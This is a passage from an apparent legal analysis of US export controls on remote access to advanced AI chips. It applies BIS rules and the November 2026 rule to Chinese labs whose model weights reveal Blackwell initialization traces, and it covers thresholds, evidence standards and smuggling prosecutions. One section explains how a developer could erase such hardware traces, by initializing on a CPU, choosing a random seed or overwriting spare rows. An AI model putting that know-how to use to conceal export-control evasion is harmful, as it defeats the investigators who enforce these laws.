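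According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS already required a license before the new control on remote access to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China and the other listed countries, or with an ultimate parent there. BIS called the new control a "logical extension" of this requirement.

How the passage affects past rentals depends on what "for" means. On a narrow reading, a chip is for a Chinese company when that company or its subsidiary receives it. The passage would confirm the headquarters test and not restrict ordinary rentals. On a broad reading, a chip is also for a Chinese company when a Malaysian operator buys it to serve that company. The supplier would then have needed a license for the original shipment, even though the customer's later access was not an export.

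The rest of the introduction fits the narrow reading better. BIS wrote that it was "establishing new restrictions" on chips for overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If all of those shipments had already required a license, the restrictions would not have been new. In its press release, BIS (2026) also wrote of aligning protections on remote access with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of technology, which suggests that the existing controls mainly covered shipments.

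The broad reading is more plausible for a cluster an operator built for a single Chinese customer. BIS could argue that shipments to such a cluster had always been for that customer, and that the new rule was needed for data centers with many customers. The press release also described the rule as preventing companies from circumventing existing restrictions. That wording may reflect a belief that some of these arrangements were already abusive, although a company can sometimes circumvent a rule without breaking it.

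BIS gave existing data centers 90 days to get a license if they wanted to continue providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Those that continued without one would face "future export restrictions". That would be an odd response if BIS thought the services had been illegal from the start. BIS could still pursue a supplier, though, over an earlier shipment that had required a license.

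BIS also cannot change what the law was in 2025 by describing it differently in 2026. A court would look mainly at the regulations in force at the time of the shipment, and a defendant would point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions. On the day the rule took effect, Wiley still described remote access as having been outside the controls until then. But its statement is about data centers providing access, so it does not fully answer an argument about the shipment that supplied them.

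### Five cases with the same trace

In each of these hypothetical cases, a Chinese laboratory initializes and trains a model on B200s in early 2026. The chips left Taiwan in the second half of 2025, and BIS granted no license. The published weights have the same 148-SM layout in every case.

In the first case, a Malaysian-owned company buys the chips for its cloud business and rents a cluster to the laboratory. Probably nobody broke a rule that BIS was enforcing, because the supplier sold to a Malaysian company, the operator kept the chips, and the laboratory received only a service. The shipment lacked the license that the AI Diffusion Rule formally required, but BIS would find it very hard to punish a supplier for ignoring a requirement it had publicly said it would not enforce. Lawyers would disagree more seriously if the operator had bought the chips for this one laboratory under a long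 contract. The supplier would then be the party most at risk, but only if BIS persuaded a court that the shipment was for the Chinese laboratory.

In the second case, the laboratory's own Malaysian subsidiary buys the chips. BIS holds that the supplier needed a license, so the supplier probably committed a violation, and its main defense would be that it lacked fair notice. The subsidiary and its parent could also be liable if they caused the violation, for example by hiding who owned the subsidiary. This case differs legally from the first because of who took delivery. If the subsidiary belonged to a different Chinese company, which rented the chips to the laboratory, the shipment would raise the same problem, but the laboratory would be a customer and might not know how that company had bought them.

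In the third case, a shell company in Malaysia buys the chips to smuggle them into China, and the laboratory uses them there. This is a violation under every version of the rules since Blackwell went on sale. The people who sent the chips to China without a license are responsible, and so is anyone who knowingly helped them. The original supplier may also be responsible if it knew about the plan or deliberately ignored signs of it. The laboratory breaks General Prohibition Ten if it buys or uses the chips knowing they were smuggled. Lawyers would have little to dispute about the license requirement itself and would mostly argue about who knew what.

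In the fourth case, a genuine Malaysian cloud company buys the chips, runs them for several months and then sells them to a dealer who takes them to China. The first shipment was as lawful as in the first case, since nobody planned to send the chips elsewhere. The later shipment to China is an unlicensed reexport, and the dealer is responsible for it. The cloud company is also responsible if it knew the dealer's plan. The original supplier probably did nothing wrong. Lawyers might disagree about whether the cloud company should have recognized the plan, especially if the dealer offered far more than the local price.

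The order of events also matters, because the laboratory could have rented the chips in Malaysia and finished training its model before the dealer moved them. The move would then be a violation involving the same chips that left the trace, but the laboratory would have used them lawfully to train the model.

In the fifth case, the laboratory rents the same Malaysian cluster as in the first, but trains the model for a Chinese military intelligence agency. If the operator knew this, BIS's May 2025 policy statement suggests that it needed a license for the change in end use. The supplier could also be liable if it knew about the plan when it shipped the chips, and so could an American who knowingly supported the training. If the laboratory hid its customer from everyone else, BIS could accuse the laboratory of causing an unlicensed transfer, but the operator's lack of knowledge would be a good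 defense.

Lawyers could still disagree about whether a remote customer's project changes the end use of a chip that stays with the same operator. The operator would cite the 2009 opinion, and BIS would answer that the opinion was about computing services in general and did not override the rules on dangerous end uses. The government's case would also be weaker if the customer were an ordinary army unit that wanted a model to schedule truck repairs, because the policy statement concerned only military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

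## What the November 2026 rule changes

A supplier that ships 1,000 B200s to a Malaysian cloud company, knowing that the company will rent them to a laboratory in Hangzhou, now needs a license for two reasons. A new section of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a license for chips for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS has also extended its license requirement for advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia. BIS did not enforce either requirement before November 19, 2026.

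### How § 744.24 works

A license is necessary when all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, or computers that contain them.
2. That person or company has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that serves companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.
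3. The data center gives those companies access to more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips added together.
4. The computing is not for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed.

The location of the data center makes no difference. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies to sending Blackwell chips to China.

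BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, so a supplier that never asks will find it harder to deny having "knowledge".

The section also covers chips that are already abroad. A cloud company might buy 1,000 B200s for customers in Japan, lose those customers, and offer the chips to a Chinese laboratory. This change of use needs a license, even though the original supplier knew nothing about it, and the data center's owner or operator normally has to get it. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale.

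The licensing duty thus falls on the companies that supply the chips or run the data center, not on the laboratory that uses the chips remotely. A laboratory could still be liable for causing a violation, for example by renting through a Singapore shell company that hides its Chinese parent.

Operators can't avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips between buildings. Two sites with 200 B200s each for Chinese customers would both be under it, but if they were "linked data centers", their chips would be counted together and exceed it. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that train one model together might well qualify. The rule is less clear when a laboratory rents from two unrelated operators and connects the machines itself, since the operators may not know about each other.

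The recommender exception doesn't cover training a general-purpose language model, so it would not have applied to any of the six models. It could still make enforcement harder. A company that runs a video app could use the same servers to recommend videos at some times and train a language model at others, and an inspector could not detect the training by counting chips.

### The threshold in chips

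A chip's TPP is its score at whichever bit length scores highest, ignoring a shortcut called sparsity that skips some of the calculations. A B200 can do about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000. The B300 is no faster at 16 bits, but its faster four-bit arithmetic raises its TPP to about 54,000. The table divides 12 million by each chip's approximate TPP.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Complete servers or racks |
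|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 759 | 94 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 eight-chip servers |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4 NVL72 racks |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 27 eight-chip servers |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2 NVL72 racks |

All of DePue's best estimates for the five training runs exceed the threshold. The smallest, 500 to 600 chips for MiniMax-M3, comes to at least 18 million TPP. The estimate for Kimi K3, 2,000 to 3,000 chips, would come to at least 80 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold.

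DePue's lowest estimate for MiniMax-M3, 200 chips, would be within the threshold whether they were B200s or B300s. The lowest estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 250 chips, would be within it for B200s but over it for B300s, and the two types can't be told apart from the trace. The lowest estimates for the other three runs are all over the threshold, so a data center repeating one of those runs today would be over it too, if it had all the chips and the estimates are right.

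The threshold limits how much computing power a data center provides at once, but not how long a customer uses it. At the 35% utilization DePue assumed, 333 B200s could pretrain V4-Flash in about 110 days. Pretraining V4-Pro would take about 14 months, which is slow for a company trying to keep up with its competitors. A server with eight B200s, enough to generate a model's starting values, has a TPP of 288,000, or 2.4% of the threshold.

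Whether an operator reaches the threshold also depends on whose use it has to add up. If three Chinese laboratories each rent 150 B200s at one site, each is below the threshold, but their total is 16.2 million TPP. In the introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from what they provide to other customers, which suggests that the combined Chinese total counts. The firm also identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as important subjects for public comment.

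### Malaysia and four other countries

The second license requirement applies to advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within one of those countries. It applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

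Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement. In return, they must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says the reporting duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The exemption does not extend to § 744.24, so a US cloud company in Johor can receive 1,000 B200s for its Malaysian customers without a license, but it needs one to receive them for a laboratory in Hangzhou.

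| Shipment after November 19, 2026 | License because of the country? | License under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s to a Malaysian company in Malaysia, for local customers | Yes | No |
| 1,000 B200s to a US company in Malaysia, for local customers | No, but someone must report it | No |
| 1,000 B200s to a US company in Malaysia, for a Chinese laboratory | No, but someone must report it | Yes |
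| 1,000 B200s to a Japanese company in Japan, for a Chinese laboratory | No | Yes |
| 100 B200s to a Japanese company in Japan, for a Chinese laboratory | No | No |

The last row assumes that the data center has no other Chinese customers. The Japanese examples also show why BIS needed § 744.24 as well as a list of countries. A list alone would have encouraged Chinese companies to rent elsewhere, as Moonshot was already trying to do in Europe.

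### Rentals that began before the rule

The rule does not by itself make earlier rentals unlawful. Under § 744.24, whether a supplier needs a license depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction, and the section did not exist before November 19. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly allowed it. BIS has made broader claims about earlier deployments, but any case based on those claims would have to rely on the older regulations.

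Data centers that were already providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day allowance. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, gives December 21 as their arrival deadline. A server maker that sends new chips in December to a data center above the threshold can't rely on the 90-day period, which covers only existing service.

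It is unclear how BIS would punish an operator that ignored the February deadline, because keeping the same chips in the same building for the same customer is arguably not an export, reexport or transfer. This may be why BIS threatened "future export restrictions" instead of calling continued service a violation. The threat could still work, since a cloud company that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers.

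According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule substantially narrows BIS's old position that cloud computing is outside the EAR but does not entirely reverse it. For example, a provider still needs no license under § 744.24 to rent 50 B200s to a Chinese company from a data center with no other Chinese customers.

### What a Blackwell trace in a later model would show

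A Blackwell trace doesn't show when a model was initialized, because the same seed, software and chip type produce the same starting values in October 2026 and in October 2027. A model released after the rule may therefore have been initialized before it.

A model released in May 2027 might have had three months of pretraining and two months of post-training. Its developer would have initialized it around December 2026, after the rule took effect but during the 90-day period for existing services. The chips could have been in the data center since 2025. If the rental was also lawful when it began, the developer could have done the pretraining without anyone breaking the new rule, despite the release date.

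The trace in a model released in late 2027 could also come from older weights, as K3.1-Pro's may have come from K3. If the model can accurately describe events from March 2027, some of its training must have happened after them, but that doesn't show when its starting values were set.

By late 2027, a completely new model with a Blackwell trace would have fewer lawful explanations than the six models from 2026 have. Several would remain:

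- BIS may have granted a license. The case-by-case policy makes this more plausible for an overseas rental than for a shipment to China.
- The data center may have stayed within the threshold. This is easy if the developer used Blackwell only for the starting values and trained the model on other chips.
- The developer may have initialized the model before February 17, 2027, at a data center that was already serving Chinese customers.
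- The supplier may not have known about the Chinese customer. That protects the supplier, but an operator that knew would still have needed a license for a change of use.
- The chips may have been in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers there and use them from abroad.

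The last possibility follows from the structure of the EAR. Installing a chip in Texas is not an export or a reexport, and it is not an in-country transfer, which has to take place in a foreign country. The phrase "wherever located" in BIS's description of § 744.24 doesn't change that, because the section still requires an export, reexport, or in-country transfer.

A model's size could help to exclude some of these explanations. If a developer started a model as large as V4-Pro after February 17 and released it by the end of 2027, a single data center within the threshold could not have done all the pretraining, because that would take 14 months and only about ten were available. But an analyst would first have to establish, from evidence other than the trace, that the developer started the model after February 17 and did all the training on Blackwell chips in one place.

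The trace still can't show whether chips were rented or smuggled, but the rule can change how common each route is. If overseas operators stop serving Chinese laboratories and the laboratories replace the rented capacity with smuggled servers, a larger share of new Blackwell traces will come from smuggled chips. An analyst should then assign smuggling a higher probability before examining a model's weights.

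### Reactions and proposed laws

Chips already appear to be moving out of data centers. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that the reseller GPU Mart credited the rule with a surge in B300 sales, though a reseller has an interest in exaggerating a surge. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. If these accounts are right, some chips that Chinese companies used to rent in known buildings could end up with buyers BIS can't trace.

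Suppliers seem to have reacted more strongly than the rule requires. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, which Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order, and banks have paused loans for related projects. The rule allows such shipments with a license, and many shipments to US companies without one. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and use overseas data centers to serve their users.

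Moving the training to China would not avoid § 744.24 if the overseas capacity stayed above the threshold, because BIS referred to computing power for both training and running models. The move could make violations harder to find, since US officials have less access to data centers in Inner Mongolia than in Johor.

Enforcement was difficult before the rule, even for physical shipments. Nanos and colleagues found that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. The gap includes lawful trade through other countries, because China records where a product was made while Taiwan records where it goes first. Nanos and colleagues give more weight to the average price of servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Some could be H200 servers, since BIS eased its licensing policy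 for those in January 2026.

The new country requirement lets BIS examine a buyer before chips reach Malaysia, but it does little about chips already there. BIS would need help from the host governments to find those. BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to tighten controls on the chips they can buy.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The unusual authorship doesn't make the rule invalid, but it may help explain why lawyers have found parts of it unexpected. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could then revise the threshold or the treatment of linked sites.

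The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, would give BIS a firmer basis for controlling rentals by letting it regulate remote use without having to identify an export or a transfer. That could cover a rental that continues unchanged after February 17, and perhaps Chinese companies' use of chips in the United States. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* on November 12 that this bill or a similar one would probably advance. They support some restrictions but warned that badly designed ones would harm US interests.

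The Senate has to pass the Remote Access Security Act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or its supporters will have to introduce it again. In their December article, Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act as upcoming legislation, along with another bill called MATCH.

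## What evidence would prove a violation

BIS has to build an enforcement case around a particular export, reexport or transfer, whether it relies on the old rules or the new one. Suppose it suspects that a Malaysian distributor sold 70 B200 servers in late 2025 to a buyer who took them to Shenzhen, where a laboratory used them to start training a model. For each point in the case, the table compares the evidence the model's weights would provide with the records that could settle it.

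| Fact to establish | What the weights contribute | Records that could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The item | Strong evidence that the laboratory used some Blackwell chip | Invoices, product specifications, serial numbers |
| The transaction | Nothing | Contracts, payments, shipping papers, customs filings |
| The destination or end user | Nothing about the place, and only the developer's name as a possible user | Serial numbers found on site, hosting contracts, network logs, company registers |
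| The missing license | Nothing | BIS's licensing records |
| The responsible person | Nothing about who sold or shipped the chips | Emails, signatures, bank and ownership records |
| That person's state of mind | Nothing | Messages, false paperwork, testimony |

An invoice is better evidence than the trace, even for identifying the item. It lists the product's name, so anyone can look up the chip's TPP and the license requirement. The trace would show only that the laboratory had used a Blackwell chip, which might not be one of the 560 the distributor sold.

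If the same serial number appears on the distributor's invoice and on a machine in Shenzhen, the machine the distributor sold went to China. Customs filings can show what the shipper told the authorities. An exporter sending servers from the United States has to declare their value, destination and recipient, so if it declared a warehouse in Malaysia as the destination, the filing could be evidence of deception as well as of the shipment. But many Blackwell chips go straight from Taiwan to Southeast Asia, and BIS would need help from other governments to get the filings for those shipments.

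For a rental, the hosting contract matters more. It should identify the customer, the number of chips and the start date, which BIS would need to apply the 12 million TPP threshold. A contract signed before the operator ordered the chips would also support the argument that the operator bought them for one Chinese customer. Network logs can show which accounts controlled the machines and when, although a customer can hide its location by connecting through a server in another country.

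BIS can check for a license in its own files, and the Federal Rules of Evidence let an official certify that a diligent search found none. Outsiders can't check because license applications are confidential. In a November 12 letter, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee and its House counterpart asked the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia's license applications (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They alleged that the department had approved sales to Chinese front companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. The letter concerned licensed H200 sales, not Blackwell, but ruling out a license for the chips behind the six models would require the same records.

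### Civil and criminal cases

BIS can bring a civil case before an administrative law judge, where it has to prove each necessary fact by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the fact is more likely true than not. For an unlicensed export, it doesn't have to prove that the company knew about the license requirement. The fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and BIS can also bar the company from dealing in goods subject to the EAR.

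Fortune (2026) reported that BIS announced a $252 million civil penalty in February 2026 against Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. The company had shipped $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice that amount and made up 60% of the nearly $420 million in BIS penalties that Eye on China counted over 12 months.

In a criminal case, the Justice Department has to prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, including that the defendant acted willfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not necessarily which regulation it broke. A person can get up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

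The difference between civil and criminal liability could decide a case about a seller that supplied a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in late 2025. BIS could try to establish a civil violation with the invoice, the subsidiary's ownership records and the absence of a license, and the seller would reply that it lacked fair notice. A prosecutor would need more, such as an email in which the seller advised the buyer to hide its Chinese parent. The same conduct can also lead to both civil and criminal penalties. Fortune reports that the chip-design software company Cadence agreed in July 2025 to pay both BIS and the Justice Department. Cadence admitted in its plea agreement that employees had transferred sensitive technology to a Chinese university.

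Under the lower civil standard, the traces might seem able to prove a violation by themselves. If someone established that 60% of the Blackwell chips Chinese developers use are smuggled, a Blackwell trace would seem to make smuggling more likely than not.

Courts have resisted this kind of reasoning. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said that a bus had forced her off the road, and she sued the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts rejected her case, even though the odds perhaps favored her. The 60% figure would have a similar weakness, since it describes Chinese developers in general and not what a particular developer did. BIS would also lack a seller, a shipment and a date.

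### Evidence of a type and evidence of one chip

The Blackwell traces are what forensic scientists call class evidence, which narrows the source to a group, because every working B200 and B300 leaves the same layout. The size and tread of a shoe print are also class evidence, since thousands of pairs share them. Individual evidence points to one member of the group, as a cut in the sole can when it also appears in the print.

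Class evidence is often better at ruling out a source than at identifying one. If a prosecutor claimed that DeepSeek had initialized V4-Flash on a smuggled GB300 rack, the 148-SM layout would be strong evidence against the claim. The layout would be consistent with a smuggled B200 server, but equally consistent with any other B200.

Evidence that identifies a particular chip has to come from the chip itself. In 2026 researchers described a test that measures how long each of a chip's streaming multiprocessors takes to fetch data from each region of its memory. Tiny physical differences give each chip its own pattern of delays. On an RTX 5090, a Blackwell chip for gaming computers, the pattern typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load. The test also told different Blackwell chips apart with 100% accuracy.

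The same researchers estimated a B200 server's location from how long messages took to travel between it and 169 points on the internet. Their estimate was within 44 kilometers of the data center where the server was supposed to be. That is accurate enough to tell Johor from Inner Mongolia, but may not be accurate enough to tell Johor from Singapore.

Both measurements require someone to run code on the server. To recognize a smuggled chip, an inspector would also need an earlier measurement of it, perhaps from before the sale. A model's starting values contain none of this information.

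The recovered seed could be more specific than the layout, but it identifies a computing job, not a chip. Suppose investigators seize a server and find a settings file with the same seed, block sizes and software version as Kimi K3. If the seed is a common choice such as 42, the match means little. An unusual seed would be good evidence that the file belongs to the job that created K3, or a copy of it. Logs that tied the job to a machine with a known serial number would then link K3 to that machine, which the weights alone can't do.

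### Two smuggling prosecutions

In the first case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. The authorities traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

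Click2Houston (2025) described the case as the first of its kind. Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in the same investigation. They allege that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. They also allege that Yuan agreed to tell inspectors not to mention China and discussed what story would persuade officials to release detained goods. The Wire China reported that both men pleaded not guilty.

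The chips in Hsu's case were all Hopper, so a Hopper trace is no evidence that a developer's chips were legal. The Wire China notes that prosecutors announced the case on the day the US government said it would allow H200 sales to China. The policy change didn't help Hsu because his case depended on the law when the chips were shipped.

The second case concerns the alleged $2.5 billion diversion of Super Micro servers to China. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

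Much of the reported evidence is about deceiving inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China and that the inspectors saw non-working dummies. Prosecutors also have a recording from December 2025 in which, they say, Sun and others use a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection.

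Individual evidence is only as reliable as the method used to collect it. An inspector who reads only labels can be fooled, because someone can loosen the stickers on real servers with a hair dryer and move them to dummies. An inspector who switches on each server and reads the identification numbers stored in its chips would be much harder to fool, since a dummy wouldn't start at all.

Sun's conviction is the only one in the case so far. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors want it, and his sentencing is set for September 2027. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant, Steven Chang, remains at large, so the allegations against them are unproven. In both investigations, prosecutors could make their case without showing which AI model anyone had trained.

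A case in Taiwan shows how a match of chip types could mislead. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 B300 servers had entered China. At eight chips each, that would be 592 chips. MiniMax-M3 has the layout of a B200 or B300, and DePue's best estimate for its training is 500 to 600 chips. The servers would fit both the layout and the estimate, but so would many lawful clusters, and no published evidence connects MiniMax to these servers. An investigator would need delivery records, serial numbers or someone who had worked with the machines to establish that connection.

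### How investigators could use the traces

Investigators can still use the traces to narrow their search. Kimi K3's layout suggests GB200s or GB300s, and DePue's best estimate is 2,000 to 3,000 chips, enough to fill 28 to 42 NVL72 racks. Someone following up the US allegation that Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand could begin with large deliveries of those racks to Thai data centers before K3's release. There should be far fewer of these deliveries to check than Nvidia sales across Southeast Asia. The search could miss the right machines if Moonshot initialized K3 elsewhere.

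Investigators can also use the traces to check what a company says about its hardware. If DeepSeek told BIS that it had never used Blackwell chips, V4-Flash would be strong evidence that this was false. Making a false statement to BIS during an investigation violates the EAR, so the trace could help prove that offense without any evidence of where the chips were. But the starting values could not disprove a narrower statement, such as that DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash on H800s.

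A trace can also make a witness more believable. Suppose an engineer says that Moonshot set up K3 on rented GB300s in Thailand. The layout supports the claim about GB300s, while the location and rental come from the engineer's account. The support would be stronger if the engineer had described the chips before DePue published, because anyone can now learn the chip type from the study.

Before prosecutors could present the traces to a jury, the judge would have to decide whether the method was reliable enough. Judges consider whether others have tested a method, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it. The 24 correct readings would help, but independent replication would help more. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) notes that DePue's public scripts and samples cover five models. One of the five is the older DeepSeek-V3, so the public material covers at most four of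 the six Blackwell models.

### How a developer could avoid leaving a trace

A developer can avoid the trace by generating the starting values on a central processor (CPU) and copying them to the Blackwell chips, which can be a small code change in PyTorch. PyTorch uses a different generator on a CPU, and according to Jones, who cites its documentation, the same seed can give different results on a CPU and a GPU. Someone might still recover the seed, but the values would contain no Blackwell layout.

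Generating the initial weights would take little computing time. If one CPU core generated 100 million values per second, it would finish all 1.6 trillion weights in a model the size of V4-Pro in about four and a half hours. The developer would do this once, before a training run lasting weeks or months.

A developer could hide the chip in other ways. It could choose a random 64-bit seed, which a search like DePue's would almost certainly miss. It could replace the spare rows with new random numbers after training, although weaker traces might remain in the rest of the model. Or it could initialize the model on an old H100 and then train it on Blackwell chips, which would leave a genuine Hopper pattern in the model.

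Before November 2026, few developers had a reason to take these precautions, and DeepSeek can't remove the traces from copies of V4 that people have already downloaded. But any developer that wants to hide the hardware behind a new model now knows what to change.

The absence of a trace will therefore be weaker evidence in future. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model was initialized on Blackwell. If 80% of Blackwell models kept a readable trace, finding none would lower that probability to 17%. If developers took precautions and only 10% kept one, finding none would lower it only to 47%.

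A Blackwell trace in a new model would still be good evidence that Blackwell chips were used, because a Chinese developer has little reason to fake one. It might also become slight evidence against smuggling, because a laboratory with smuggled chips has more to hide than one that rents lawfully. If only laboratories with smuggled chips take precautions against leaving traces, a larger share of the remaining traces will come from lawful rentals.

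### Responses to the study

As of early December 2026, there was no known public response to the study from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Ant Group, Nvidia or the Commerce Department, though a statement in Chinese or a comment to a single news outlet could easily have gone unnoticed. Even if none has responded, that would be weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a company that rents chips lawfully may also want to keep its suppliers private.

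Members of Congress were already asking about Nvidia's exports because of separate press reports alleging that a Megaspeed executive with a close personal relationship with Jensen Huang was working for Chinese intelligence. On November 11, the day before DePue published, lawmakers asked three parts of the government to preserve their records on exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Their letter, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited reports that the Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed for diverting chips to China.

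More requests followed the study, but none is known to have focused on the traces. Three House chairmen asked Huang, a senior Commerce official and Nvidia's general counsel to appear before Congress, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). On November 18 another chairman, Brett Guthrie, requested briefings from Nvidia and the Commerce Department, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*.

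On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint House report on Chinese open-weight models. None of its five main findings is about training hardware, although the report would have been a natural place to discuss the traces. The closest finding is that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models depends on capabilities extracted from American ones.

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 and told the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This went further than Nvidia's earlier statements that it had seen no evidence of smuggling. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and he didn't connect any smuggled computer to the six models.

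The committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. BIS is part of his department, so senators could ask him whether it licensed any Blackwell chips for the four companies.
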